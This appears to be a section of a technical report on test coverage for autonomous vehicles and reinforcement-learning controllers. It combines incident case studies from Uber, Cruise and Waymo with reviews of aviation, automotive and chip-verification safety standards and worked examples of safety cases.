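On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reported in 2019 that the car's sensors detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, but the software did not account for pedestrians who, like her, cross outside a crosswalk. It classified her in turn as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object. Each time the label changed, the software stopped using her earlier positions to predict her movement, so it failed to recognize that she was moving into the car's path.

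The software registered an imminent collision 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had programmed it to hold back emergency braking for one second, to avoid braking for false alarms. The company had also switched off the car's factory-fitted emergency braking during automated driving.

This is an unconsidered state, because the design left out a common way of crossing the road. ISO 21448, a safety standard for road vehicles, would class such a situation as an unknown unsafe scenario if nobody had identified it beforehand. A test with a pedestrian crossing mid-block would probably have exposed the fault. However, the missing scenario explains only why the software failed, not why the human backup failed as well. The NTSB gave the probable cause as the safety operator's failure to watch the road while looking at a phone, and also criticised Uber's oversight of its operators.

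### Cruise in San Francisco, 2023

Nusca (2026), in *What California regulators want from Waymo*, cites the Cruise accident of October 2023 as a warning of how quickly a safety incident can derail a business. A human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi, which braked but still struck her. Its software misclassified the impact as a collision with the side of the car, so the car began to pull over, which is often sensible after a minor crash. But the woman was under the car, and it dragged her about 20 feet.

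The car's response failed in a state that followed an error. Ordinary driving almost never puts a person under a car, and a crash test that ended at impact would have stopped before the decision that caused the dragging. Cruise recalled the software so that its cars would remain stationary after a crash of this kind.

Faulty perception is an equally good explanation. If the software had located the woman correctly, even a simple rule against moving would have prevented the second injury. The two explanations are hard to separate because perception tends to be least reliable in states that engineers have rarely tested. Regulators also objected to how Cruise had disclosed the accident, which is unrelated to coverage. The California State Assembly notes that the company lost its California permits for deployment and driverless testing. Its owner, General Motors, stopped funding the robotaxi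 business in 2024.

### Waymo and school buses

In autumn 2025, Waymo's robotaxis began to pass school buses that were loading or unloading children. The cars stopped or slowed as they should, then set off again while the bus's red lights were still flashing. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo filed with the US road-safety regulator, traces the cause:

1. The software already had a feature that kept cars from blocking priority vehicles, including buses.
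2. A release dated 20 August changed how the software predicted what other road users would do.
3. With the new predictions, the software sometimes classed the car as blocking the very bus it had stopped for, or another priority vehicle.
4. It then moved the car on to clear the way.

Waymo linked 12 citations from police or school authorities to this fault, which caused no collisions. By 17 November, Waymo had updated all 3,067 affected cars to prioritize staying stopped for school buses.

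Stopping for a school bus and making way for a bus were each familiar, but the combination was new, and the two rules now conflicted. Tests before the August release could have covered stopped school buses thoroughly and still missed the fault, because it appeared only after the prediction method changed. Any claim about test coverage therefore has to specify the software version. Engineers can also fairly call this a conflict between rules, since more experience of stopped buses would not by itself have settled which rule should take priority.

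An incident in Austin on 12 January 2026, after the update, had a different cause. According to the preliminary account in NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a Waymo car stopped for a school bus and sent remote staff the prompt "is this a school bus with active signals?" An agent in Michigan answered "No", and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still extended. Five other vehicles also passed the bus, and there was no crash.

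The car had handled the situation correctly until it received a wrong answer, so any gap was in a state that follows an error. A test could have supplied the same wrong answer and checked whether the software would override it. The more obvious explanation is a human mistake, which nobody could have predicted from a map of the car's own states. The NTSB had not determined a probable cause when it published this account, and Audacy reports that the agency later added an incident from 25 March to the investigation.

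The problem was still open in November 2026. NHTSA began a review of 2,895 Waymo vehicles to determine whether the 2025 update had worked (Claims Journal, *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations*, 2026). Most of the incidents under review happened after Waymo said it had finished the update. Schools had recorded 19 violations in Austin and six in Atlanta. Waymo replied that it had received no school-bus citation since March (St-Pierre, *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions liées*, 2026). This is encouraging but incomplete, because a violation leads to a citation only if somebody records it, and schools close for the summer.

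### Waymo and the San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo had prepared its cars to treat junctions with dark lights as four-way stops, in some cases after asking remote staff to confirm that it is safe to proceed. *Autonomously navigating the real world* (Waymo, 2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day.

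The system worked for the first few hours. At about 5 pm, requests for confirmation rose far above the usual level and staff took longer to answer them. Some cars waited at junctions for a reply, which added to the congestion. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 pm.

A small excess of requests is enough to cause long delays. If staff can answer nine requests a minute and ten arrive, the backlog grows by one a minute, and after an hour a new request has to wait almost seven minutes. (These figures are only illustrative.)

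In answers to the state regulator, Waymo (2026) counted 829 of its cars in the affected area between noon and 11 pm. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more in which a car could not proceed without outside help. After more than 96% of these stops, the car drove on by itself. Waymo pointed out that some stops had other causes, such as ordinary congestion.

*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) reports that officials identified 42 incidents involving driverless cars that afternoon and evening, compared with six on the previous Saturday. One stationary Waymo delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes, and others blocked fire crews. Emergency dispatchers made 31 calls to Waymo's hotline and spent most of the two and a half hours on hold.

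A single dark signal was a known state, but the combination of many dark signals at once, a large fleet and a limited remote staff was new. The length of the queue for remote staff was not part of any one car's state, so Waymo could have tested a single car at every dark junction in the city without discovering the problem. Finding it would have required simulating the whole fleet and the people supporting it.

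Waymo called the event a novel challenge and said it had introduced the confirmation requests during early deployment, when they worked well enough in smaller outages. SFMTA counters that power cuts and earthquakes in San Francisco are foreseeable. It also describes an earlier warning from June 2025, when dispatchers called the hotline five times during an emergency without getting an effective response. Philip Koopman, a self-driving car safety specialist, told Fortune (2025) that the disruption looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software fault in the cars. His explanation fits the evidence better than a gap in the driving software, because the cars handled most dark signals correctly.

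Waymo has since added an alert for sudden rises in requests and a way to tell its cars that a region has lost power. State staff asked for its procedures for major disruptions before they approved a larger service area in August 2026. The California Public Utilities Commission's *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026) records that San Diego's transit agency had objected, citing the power cut. Staff ruled the objection out of scope, partly because another agency, the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), is responsible for the cars' driving safety. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* describes new rules that let emergency officials order driverless cars out of an area and set standards for remote staff.

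### Keeping cars out of a known gap

Once a company knows about a gap, it can keep its vehicles out of those conditions while it works on a repair. On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car on a 40 mph road detected floodwater that it might not be able to cross, slowed down and drove into it. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) covers 3,791 vehicles with this fault. Waymo's interim remedy was to keep its cars out of places and weather where they might meet a flooded higher-speed road. This applies the weak claim directly, by narrowing the operational design domain until there is evidence that the car can handle those conditions.

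The car detected the water, so perception can't be the whole explanation. The recall is specific to faster roads, so the failure may have come from a combination of flooding and speed that Waymo hadn't tested. The car may also have responded badly to a situation that Waymo had tested. The recall report doesn't describe the tests, so it doesn't show which explanation is right.

Waymo also withdrew from freeways in May 2026, after its cars entered closed construction zones. NHTSA describes software that could let a car continue through such a zone at speed. Waymo made changes and gradually resumed freeway rides from late July, but its cars entered construction zones again. On 11 November, the California DMV barred the cars from driving on freeways without a driver, and Waymo paused freeway rides in all its markets. Nusca reports that the ban will last until Waymo can show that its cars respond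 safely to construction zones and emergency vehicles.

A fleet can fail repeatedly in construction zones and still have a good overall safety record. By Waymo's own count, its cars had 82% fewer injury-causing crashes than comparable human drivers over more than 270 million driverless miles. Closed freeway lanes are a tiny part of that driving, so a serious weakness there would hardly change the figure.

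### What incident records would have to contain

Attributing an accident to a gap is easy in hindsight. If engineers describe any accident in enough detail, including the angle of the sun and the colour of the other car, its exact state will be missing from every earlier test. To test whether coverage predicts failure, they would have to fix the variables and the cells before the accident happens. An incident record would then need:

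- the software version, and the training and test coverage of that version;
- the sequence of states from well before the failure, so that investigators can separate a gap that caused an error from a state that followed one;
- conditions outside the machine's own state, such as the queue for remote help and any advice that staff gave;
- the number of times that machines entered the same region without failing.

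The last item is most often missing. Suppose 60 out of 100 failures happen in regions that testing never reached. If 60% of driving also takes place there, the failure rate is the same inside and outside those regions, and coverage does not help predict failures. If only 1% of driving takes place there, the failure rate is about 150 times as high inside those regions as outside. Both cases can produce the same list of accidents.

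Even the unusually detailed records from San Francisco are not enough to calculate a failure rate. The 1,593 stops can't simply be divided by the 7,000 dark signals, because some of the stops happened elsewhere and for other reasons. Waymo initially declined to give the number of stalled cars, citing trade secrets, according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026). It later released the total, but the city still has no access to the location or duration of each stop. The school-bus recall report likewise lists 12 citations but not the number of school buses for which the cars waited correctly.

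Racing drones would be a much easier place to start. Their developers control the simulator, can log every flight and can tolerate crashes. They could publish a coverage map for a frozen policy, fly the policy under conditions it was not trained on, and compare crash rates inside and outside the mapped region.

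## How existing safety standards use coverage

Safety engineers used coverage long before anyone trained controllers with reinforcement learning. Aviation regulators have required it for critical software for decades, chip makers use it to decide when to stop testing, and carmakers apply it to traffic scenarios. Each field counts something different, and in each, coverage is only part of the evidence.

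### Lines and decisions in aircraft software

American and European regulators accept DO-178C as the standard way to show that aircraft software is fit to fly. It sorts software into levels by the harm a failure could cause, from level A (catastrophic) to level E (no effect on safety). Testers write tests from the requirements, then measure structural coverage, which is how much of the code those tests ran.

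The strictest measure, modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC), applies only to level A. It requires tests to show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. *A Practical Tutorial on Modified Condition/Decision Coverage* (Hayhurst, Veerhusen and colleagues, 2001) explains it for DO-178C's predecessor, which had the same three measures at the same levels. Its example is the decision "A or B". Suppose A means the wing meets the air at too steep an angle, B means the aircraft is flying too slowly, and the software should give a stall warning if either is true.

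| Measure | Levels | Tests that satisfy it | A mistake these tests would miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statement coverage | A, B, C | Steep only | The software always warns |
| Decision coverage | A, B | Steep only; neither | The software ignores speed |
| MC/DC | A | Steep only; slow only; neither | The software stays silent when both are true |

Even MC/DC leaves one of the four combinations untested, and in this example it is the most dangerous one. Testing every combination would catch the mistake, but a decision with ten conditions would then need 1,024 tests, while MC/DC can need as few as 11.

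Regulators use structural coverage to supplement tests based on requirements, and do not treat full coverage as proof that software is correct. Hayhurst and colleagues explain that requirements-based tests show that the software does what it should, and structural coverage helps to show that it does nothing else. Suppose a programmer left in a line that silences the stall warning during maintenance. No requirement mentions the line, so no test runs it, and the coverage report flags it for investigation. Together, the two give "a greater level of confidence that there are no unintended functions".

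This is close to the weak claim about coverage, since it is mainly used to find what the tests missed. It is also stricter than counting visited cells in a state space, which does not require anyone to check what the policy did in each cell. A line of code counts as exercised only if testers have compared its behaviour with the requirement it serves.

### Why a neural network passes almost at once

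A single test can give a neural network 100% structural coverage, according to *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* by Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer. The code that runs a typical network is a short loop that, for each neuron, multiplies the inputs by the weights, adds up the results and replaces a negative total with zero. The loop's only real decision is whether the total is negative. Any state that produces a negative total in one neuron and a positive total in another therefore satisfies modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC) for that decision.

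A cart-pole policy with two layers of 64 neurons has about 4,600 weights, and the same few lines of code process all of them. If somebody replaced every weight with a random number, the pole would fall, but structural coverage would still be 100%. MC/DC examines the structure of the code, which is where the mistake would be if somebody wrote "and" instead of "or" in the stall warning, but almost everything that could be wrong in a network is in its weights.

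Structural coverage also loses much of its link to requirements when applied to a neural network. In ordinary software, every line should serve some requirement, so an unexecuted line is suspicious. Bezzecchi and colleagues point out that people cannot interpret individual weights, which limits how far engineers can trace them to requirements. Neuron coverage provides some of the lost detail, but the mountain car experiment gave little reason to rely on it. Structural coverage is still useful for the conventional code around a network, such as the code that limits its commands.

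### Coverage plans for chips

Mistakes in a chip are very expensive to correct after manufacture, so before testing a design, engineers list the situations that the tests must produce. This approach is called coverage-driven verification. *Assessing Behaviour Coverage in a Multi-Agent System Simulation for Autonomous Vehicle Testing* (Franco-Vivo, 2025) describes the testbench, a program that surrounds the design, sends it inputs, checks its responses and records coverage. The inputs are usually random within limits, and engineers adjust the limits when a listed situation fails to occur.

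For a memory buffer with 16 slots, engineers might list three conditions (empty, partly full and full) and two operations (read and write), which makes six combinations. If the test program reads twice as often as it writes, the buffer will be full in only about one step in 131,000, so a test of 10,000 steps would probably never include a write to a full buffer. The coverage report would show that this combination was not tested. If the engineers then make writes twice as common as reads, the buffer will be full about half of the time.

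Of the established practices, functional coverage in chip verification is the closest to state-space coverage, because it can count internal states that arise from the chip's own operation, such as a full buffer. The main difference is how engineers choose what to count. They list a full buffer because designers often make mistakes in handling it, whereas a uniform grid over a controller's state treats every cell alike.

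Engineers could draw up a similar list for cart-pole, which might include the cart being close to the end of the track and moving outwards while the pole leans the same way. But they would know less about what to include, because no document shows where a network's behaviour changes, whereas a chip's design documents show that the buffer has a limit.

### Traffic scenarios

Road-vehicle standards mostly deal with conditions outside the car. ISO 21448, published in 2022, concerns harm that occurs even though nothing has broken, for instance because a camera cannot pick out a pedestrian against a low sun. It divides all scenarios into four areas. The examples here are invented:

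| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| Known | A queue of cars on a dry road | Low sun that blinds the camera |
| Unknown | An unusual vehicle that the car happens to handle well | A mirrored tanker that the camera mistakes for open road |

Carmakers have to reduce the risk from both known and unknown hazards to an acceptable level. For known hazards, they can change the design or restrict where the car drives, then test each scenario again. They have no list of unknown hazards, so they search for them, for instance with long drives on public roads or randomised simulations. A car could therefore pass every listed scenario without being tested on any of the unknown hazards.

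ISO 21448 sets no percentage for scenario coverage. Manufacturers choose their own criteria for acceptable risk and derive test targets from them. One possible target is a distance to drive without a hazardous event, calculated with the rule for failure-free tests. A Good-Turing estimate of how often new kinds of scenario still appear in the drives could complement it.

ISO 21448 applies to functions that depend on complex sensors and algorithms, however those algorithms were developed. Its scope therefore includes a policy trained by reinforcement learning, but it has no specific procedure for checking which states the policy visited during training.

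To measure scenario coverage, testers must define a scenario. Franco-Vivo uses a common definition in which a scene is a snapshot of the road, the weather and everything that moves, and a scenario is how one scene develops into the next. Testers usually describe a type of scenario with a few parameters, such as the speed of a car that cuts in and the gap it leaves. Scenario coverage is the share of parameter combinations they have tested.

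Coverage of the operational design domain works in the same way. ISO 34503 defines common terms for the domain's conditions, grouped into scenery, environmental conditions and moving elements. Four road types, five kinds of weather, three light levels and three traffic densities give 180 combinations. If the maker adds roadworks, present or absent, the total doubles to 360, and the coverage of a test programme that had tested all 180 without roadworks drops from 100% to 50%.

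### Safety cases and the new UN rules

UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products first published in 2020, requires a safety case. It lists many topics that the safety case has to address, including the operational design domain and the use of machine learning. The maker has to argue that the evidence is sufficient for the declared domain, and an independent assessor reviews the argument. The standard doesn't set a minimum level of coverage. It also doesn't prescribe a technology, so reinforcement learning is in scope.

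ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, adds guidance on artificial intelligence in road vehicles. The data properties it covers include completeness (whether the data include all the relevant conditions) and representativeness (whether those conditions appear in suitable proportions). The standard does not exclude reinforcement learning, but these properties are easiest to check on a fixed data set that engineers specify and collect before training. A policy that learns by trial and error generates its own data, so engineers would have to examine the simulator, the starting states and the log of visited states, and then test whether the final policy had retained what it learned.

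The United Nations has since adopted rules for whole vehicles. On 24 June 2026, its forum for vehicle regulations approved the first international regulation for fully driverless systems (Connected Automated Driving, *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles*, 2026). UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) describes common safety requirements and a shared method for validating the vehicles. According to GlobalAutoRegs (2026), a database of vehicle rules, this is Regulation 185 and covers cars, buses, vans, trucks and some light vehicles.

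Two parallel texts exist because countries belong to different treaties. The numbered regulation comes under a 1958 agreement that gives member countries six months to object before a new regulation can take effect, so it is unlikely to apply before early 2027. The other text, a global technical regulation, is for members of a 1998 agreement, including the United States and China, which must write it into their own law before it becomes binding.

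GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) summarises what the proposal for the global text requires of manufacturers:

- a system for managing safety within the company;
- validation in simulation, on test tracks and on real roads;
- a safety case showing that the system can safely perform the whole driving task;
- monitoring and reporting once the vehicles are in service.

These requirements apply to the complete driving system, whether or not part of it was trained by reinforcement learning. They leave manufacturers to make much of the case that their tests covered enough conditions. Monitoring vehicles in service partly fills this gap, because it can reveal conditions that nobody listed. The school-bus and floodwater recalls both began with such discoveries.

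### Data and operating domains in aviation

Aviation regulators have been more explicit and more cautious about learned systems. In 2021, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) issued its first guidance for learned systems that assist human decisions (Aviation Today, 2021). Its central idea is learning assurance, which requires engineers to show that the learning process was sound and that the result generalises to new inputs, because they cannot trace a network's behaviour to lines of code.

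Bezzecchi and colleagues explain that applicants must define requirements for the completeness and accuracy of their data, verify the data against them, and avoid critical gaps for the intended operating domain. Applicants must also quantify how well the model generalises. In a September 2026 conference paper, EASA (2026) suggests that authorities check whether validation covers "normal, abnormal and edge-case conditions". The agency has also backed research in this area, and its *MLEAP final deliverable* offers a grid to help developers choose methods for checking that a data set is complete and representative.

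What a completeness claim means depends on the domain it refers to. mefby's *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a blog post on EASA's latest concept paper, explains that the declared domain serves as a "proxy" for tracing outputs to requirements. Engineers can at least show that an output occurred within conditions the system was built to handle. Yet *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation* (2025) finds that EASA gives developers no further guidance on how to define that domain. Two companies could therefore define different domains for the same function and both report complete data.

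The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) comes closer to requiring state-space coverage. Bezzecchi and colleagues list six properties that the FAA expects applicants to address. One is data completeness, which requires the data to cover the domain of valid input values. A controller's input is the state, so for cart-pole the data would have to come from across the permitted ranges of all four variables. The definition does not specify the spacing between data points, which the grid argument depends on.

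The FAA has agreed on a way to approve one neural network, which suggests an efficient cruising altitude to pilots. Its developer, Collins Aerospace, chose a function at level D, where a failure would have only minor effects. The network replaces a conventional algorithm that needs much more computation. Engineers could in principle fill any gap in the data by using that algorithm to compute the right answers. Most reinforcement learning tasks have no existing algorithm that can do this.

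In late 2026, these rules were only beginning to address reinforcement learning. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that EASA would initially accept only supervised learning, in which a network learns from examples with known answers, and only below levels A and B. EASA (2026) has since released a proposed third issue of its concept paper, in June, that includes reinforcement learning, but concept papers are not binding.

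The binding rules are further behind. EASA's November 2025 proposal, NPA 2025-07, sets general requirements in response to the EU's AI Act. It covers supervised and unsupervised learning and leaves reinforcement learning for later, according to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*. The industry bodies SAE International and EUROCAE are also writing a joint standard, ARP6983 or ED-324. According to their slides for an FAA meeting, *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), the first issue is limited to supervised learning at level C or below.

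| Document | Status in late 2026 | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| EASA concept paper, proposed issue 3 | Consultation closed on 12 August | Included |
| EASA proposal NPA 2025-07 | Comments closed in March, replies pending in September | To follow |
| ARP6983 / ED-324, first issue | Draft, due on 31 December | Left to the second issue |

The September status comes from AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, and the date for the joint standard comes from EUROCAE's *WG-114*. WG-114 also plans a separate report, due in June 2027, on what the standard lacks for reinforcement learning. The first issue of the standard would not cover a learned policy that flew a passenger aircraft by itself, because of how the policy learned and because its failure could be catastrophic.

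The exclusion extends beyond aviation. AMLAS, the safety-case method that Imrie and colleagues adapted, is also written for supervised learning. Part of the reason is probably that an auditor can inspect a fixed set of labelled examples, whereas the data for a policy depend on a simulator, a reward and every earlier version of the policy.

### Situation coverage for robots

In a 2015 report from the University of York, Rob Alexander, Heather Hawkins and Andrew Rae proposed situation coverage, a criterion designed for robots. It measures how many of the situations a robot could face have come up in its tests. Franco-Vivo describes it as including situations inside the vehicle as well as outside it. This makes it broader than a list of road and weather conditions and potentially close to state-space coverage, though that depends largely on what testers record as a situation.

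Franco-Vivo measured it in December 2025 with simulated pedestrians on a straight two-lane road 99 metres long. The pedestrians were meant to create useful tests for a self-driving car. A test counted as interesting if a pedestrian stepped into the car's path while the car could still avoid a collision. Franco-Vivo compared six types of pedestrian, in groups of one to five, and ran 500 tests for each type and group size.

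| Pedestrian | Interesting tests, one pedestrian | Interesting tests, five pedestrians |
|---|---|---|
| Acts at random | 3.8% | 22.8% |
| Starts crossing at a random moment | 5.6% | 29.8% |
| Crosses when the car is near | 11.2% | 38.6% |
| As above, but the group elects one to cross | 11.2% | 34.0% |
| Learned by reinforcement learning | 16.0% | 40.2% |
| Plans ahead to meet the car | 14.1% | 37.0% |

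The pedestrians that acted at random had very high situation coverage but produced the fewest interesting tests. In small groups, pedestrians that made more deliberate decisions had lower coverage, partly because the simulator stopped each test as soon as it became interesting. A pedestrian that quickly stepped in front of the car left little time for further situations to arise. With five pedestrians, however, the learned and planning types reached higher coverage than the simpler types that reacted to the car's distance.

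Random pedestrians also changed direction erratically, so some of the situations they added would be rare on a real road. Franco-Vivo concludes that the learned and planning pedestrians offer the best balance of realism and useful tests. Franco-Vivo did not consider whether the car passed each test, so the study can't show whether higher situation coverage finds more failures. The study also did not measure how many of the car's own states the tests reached.

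### Full scenario coverage with unvisited states

Testers choose the parameters of a scenario, but the policy helps to determine which states follow. Suppose that a learned policy drives at 25 metres per second (90 km/h) behind another car, which brakes to a stop. The testers vary three things:

- the initial gap: 40, 60 or 80 metres;
- how hard the car in front brakes: 2, 4 or 6 metres per second squared;
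- the light: day or night.

This gives 18 combinations, and the testers run them all, so scenario coverage is 100%. In every test, the policy reacts after half a second and then brakes exactly as hard as the car in front. During that half-second, the car in front slows by at most 3 metres per second, so the tested car never closes the gap faster than that. Even in the hardest test, it stops with 27.5 metres to spare.

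The tests cover only a narrow strip of the plot of gap against closing speed. They include no state in which the car closes in at 9 metres per second, because this policy never produces that closing speed when its sensors work.

In service, the sensors drop out for one second just as the car in front, 40 metres away, brakes hard. The policy starts to react after 1.5 seconds, when the gap is about 33 metres and the closing speed is 9 metres per second. If it immediately brakes at 6 metres per second squared, it stops 2.5 metres short of the car in front. If it brakes 0.2 seconds later, it crashes. The 18 tests don't show which it will do. Training may have included such states early on, when the policy still braked late, but the policy may have since lost the ability to handle them, as in the pendulum experiment.

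The testers could add a sensor dropout to their list of scenarios if they thought of it. A map of visited states would show the gap even if they had not foreseen the cause. They could start a test directly at 33 metres and 9 metres per second, and the result would also be relevant to other causes of late braking, such as a slow computer.

If the testers had skipped all nine night-time runs, scenario coverage would have fallen to 50%, but the map of gap and closing speed would look the same, because light isn't one of its variables. Counting scenarios therefore reveals some omissions that counting states would miss.

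In fairness to the standards, a scenario defined as a development from scene to scene arguably includes what the tested car does. By that definition, the testers left out the late-braking scenario. The problem is that testers usually count coverage by the parameters they can set in advance, which stay the same when developers retrain the policy. A new version that brakes later would also score 100% on the 18 scenarios while passing through quite different states.

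## Safety cases written for reinforcement learning controllers

Most standards leave manufacturers to argue that their tests covered enough, so they have to justify any claim about coverage in a safety case. Researchers have published several methods for writing safety cases for controllers trained by reinforcement learning. Alarcon Granadeno, Chambers and Cleland-Huang (2025) propose SAFE-RL, a framework to support the development, validation and safe deployment of such controllers, and demonstrate it in three applications for small drones. Two other methods each include a worked example with test results. In both examples, the controller passed its ordinary tests but did worse when testers chose harder conditions.

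### AMLAS and its version for reinforcement learning

AMLAS stands for Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems. It takes engineers through six stages:

1. *Scoping.* Decide which of the whole system's safety requirements the learned component must meet.
2. *Requirements.* Translate these into terms that developers can build and test against.
3. *Data.* Specify the data and justify why they are sufficient.
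4. *Learning.* Train the model, record the design choices and test the result internally.
5. *Verification.* Have an independent team test the finished model.
6. *Deployment.* Test the model inside the complete system and log its errors.

At each stage, engineers fill in a template argument with their own claims and evidence, which then become part of the system's safety case. If the model fails a requirement, they go back to an earlier stage.

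AMLAS-RL, the version by Imrie and colleagues, changes the third stage most. In supervised learning, a complete dataset for an outdoor security camera needs images from both day and night. In reinforcement learning, the training plan replaces the dataset, and completeness means coverage of states and actions. The simulator must be able to produce the conditions of the operating environment, and the plan must get the policy to explore them. Accuracy depends on the simulator's physics, and relevance depends on whether its sensor readings resemble the real machine's.

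Engineers justify the data at stage 3, before they design the reward at stage 4, even though the reward influences which states the policy visits. A penalty for entering unsafe zones, for example, teaches the policy to avoid them, so it gets less practice at leaving them. Imrie and colleagues acknowledge that the two stages overlap and leave the problem for future work.

### The delivery vehicle

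The worked example is a simulated two-wheeled delivery vehicle. It has enough energy for 250 steps, in which it has to reach a goal while avoiding an obstacle and spending little time in eight unsafe zones. The network receives 48 range readings and sets the speed of each wheel.

The developers trained the controller for 500 episodes with every object placed at random. They let episodes run for up to 500 steps, well past the energy limit, to encourage exploration. They planned to record rewards, arrivals, collisions and time in unsafe zones, but not which states the policy visited. The argument for completeness therefore relies on random placement rather than measured coverage.

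An independent team then ran 500 trials with random placement and 250 in which the vehicle started 0.2 to 0.3 metres from the obstacle. It also used 5,000 trials to build a finite model for a model checker, reducing the 48 readings to four numbers.

| | Required | Developers' tests | Random trials | Trials near the obstacle | Model checker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reached the goal in time | At least 60% | 60.2% | 60.8% | 57.6% | 60.4% |
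| Average steps in unsafe zones | At most 20 in any mission | 15.94 | 15.51 | 23.48 | 17.52 |
| Hit the obstacle | At most 10% | 7.56% | 5.4% | 7.6% | 5.8% |

Imrie and colleagues judged that the vehicle met all three requirements in the random trials but broke two of them near the obstacle. They concluded that it had failed verification and advised a return to stage 3. The developers' own tests, which all used random placement, had not revealed the problem.

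Neither success rate is enough to show whether the vehicle meets the 60% requirement. A result of 60.8% in 500 trials is compatible with a true rate of about 56% to 65%, and a result of 57.6% in 250 trials with a true rate of about 51% to 64%, so both ranges include 60%. If the true rate were 60.8%, it would take about 10,000 trials to show with 95% confidence that it exceeds 60%.

Some missions must have exceeded the limit of 20 steps in unsafe zones when the average was 23.48. Some may also have exceeded it when the average was 15.51, since half of the missions could have spent 31 steps in unsafe zones and the other half none.

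A map of visited states might not have revealed the weakness near the obstacle. The ring between 0.2 and 0.3 metres from the obstacle covers about 0.16 square metres. If the arena covered 9 square metres, about nine of the 500 training episodes would have started in the ring, and others would have passed through it. The map would mark the ring as visited, even though the policy had little practice starting there.

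The first requirement sets a success rate for missions in general, so even a confirmed success rate of 57.6% near the obstacle would not necessarily violate it. If 2% of missions start near the obstacle, the weakness lowers the overall rate by less than a tenth of a percentage point. If the requirement has to hold wherever a mission starts, the same result is a failure. The safety case should specify whether the requirement applies to missions overall or to every starting position.

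An assessor would also question two of the paper's formulas. As printed, the reward adds 10 points for a collision instead of deducting them, and the property meant to check arrivals at the goal refers to collisions. The low collision rates suggest that these errors are in the paper and not in the vehicle's software, but someone has to check the software to confirm this.

### A drone in the wind

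*RL-STPA* (Senczyszyn, Havens and colleagues, 2026) starts from hazards instead of data. It adapts System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which Nancy Leveson developed to analyse accidents as failures of control instead of chains of component failures. Engineers using STPA normally ask how each control action could cause harm, for instance by coming too late or stopping too soon. A neural network has no separate parts to examine in this way, so RL-STPA divides the mission into phases and tests each one under disturbances such as wind, sensor noise and delayed commands.

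The example is a simulated delivery drone that flies through a forest. After it had trained for 20 million steps, the team tested how well it flew around a single tree in different winds. The success rates are consistent with 20 flights at each wind speed, and the last column is calculated on that assumption.

| Wind | Success rate | 95% range for the true failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 0–17% |
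| 2.25 m/s | 100% | 0–17% |
| 4.5 m/s | 95% | 0.1–25% |
| 9 m/s | 55% | 23–68% |
| 18 m/s | 40% | 36–81% |

The drop at 9 m/s is too large to be due to chance. Wind would be a hidden variable on a map of the drone's positions around the tree. RL-STPA does vary wind, because it mainly covers disturbance settings. But like scenario coverage, it doesn't record which states the drone reached under each setting.

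Senczyszyn and colleagues conclude that the drone is safe to deploy in winds up to 4.5 m/s if conditions closely match its training. Restricting the operating domain is sensible given the results, but the evidence for this limit is weak. One failure in 20 flights is compatible with a true failure rate of nearly 25%. Even in still air, the drone came closer than the required 0.25 metres, although it never hit the tree.

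The paper proposes extra training at each wind level but gives no results. Senczyszyn, Havens and colleagues (2025) had already reported a result in the slides for *Reinforcement Learning Qualification Process (RLQP)*, where adding wind to the training raised the success rate from 55% to 95%. If each figure comes from 20 flights, a difference this large would occur by chance less than 1% of the time. This supports the idea that the lack of wind in training caused the failures, but the paper's plan adds 3 million training steps per wind level, so extra practice may also have contributed. Unlike the paper, the slides show the drone keeping the required distance in still air.

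Testing one disturbance at a time may also be too lenient. Senczyszyn, Havens and colleagues (2026) found in *Reinforcement Learning Qualification Process* that failure rates in a related drone-landing task rose by up to 60% under combined disturbances when training had not prepared the policy for them.

### A coverage claim written out

Neither worked example states a complete claim about coverage. For the cart-pole on a bench, such a claim might read as follows, with invented figures:

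> Version 7 of the controller drops the pole in at most one episode in 1,000, on a level track of the stated length, with friction in the stated range and bumps below the stated force. This follows from five claims. (1) Only cart position, cart speed, pole angle, pole angular speed and friction materially affect whether the pole falls in this domain. (2) The cells are small enough for tests in part of a cell to be informative about the rest of it. (3) At most 0.5% of episodes in service leave the covered cells, which are those where version 7 has passed its tests. (4) Version 7 drops the pole inside the covered cells in at most 0.03% of episodes in service. (5) When an episode leaves the covered cells, a monitor detects this and a backup controller saves the pole at least 90% of the time.

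Extending the earlier risk split to include rescues gives a total of at most 0.08%, within the limit of 0.1%. Failures inside the covered cells contribute 0.03%, and unsuccessful rescues contribute at most 10% of 0.5%, or 0.05%.

| Part of the claim | Evidence it needs | Weakest point |
|---|---|---|
| Variables | A hazard analysis, and tests that vary conditions left out of the state | Nobody can list every condition that might matter |
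| Cell size | A limit on how fast the safety margin changes, or a proof for each whole cell | Impacts and sudden changes of action can make outcomes jump within a cell |
| Service use | Logs of the same machine doing the same job | The logs may come from another site, or from a time before this controller |
| Behaviour | Tests or proofs for the final version, weighted by service use | The simulator may be wrong, and retraining makes the results obsolete |
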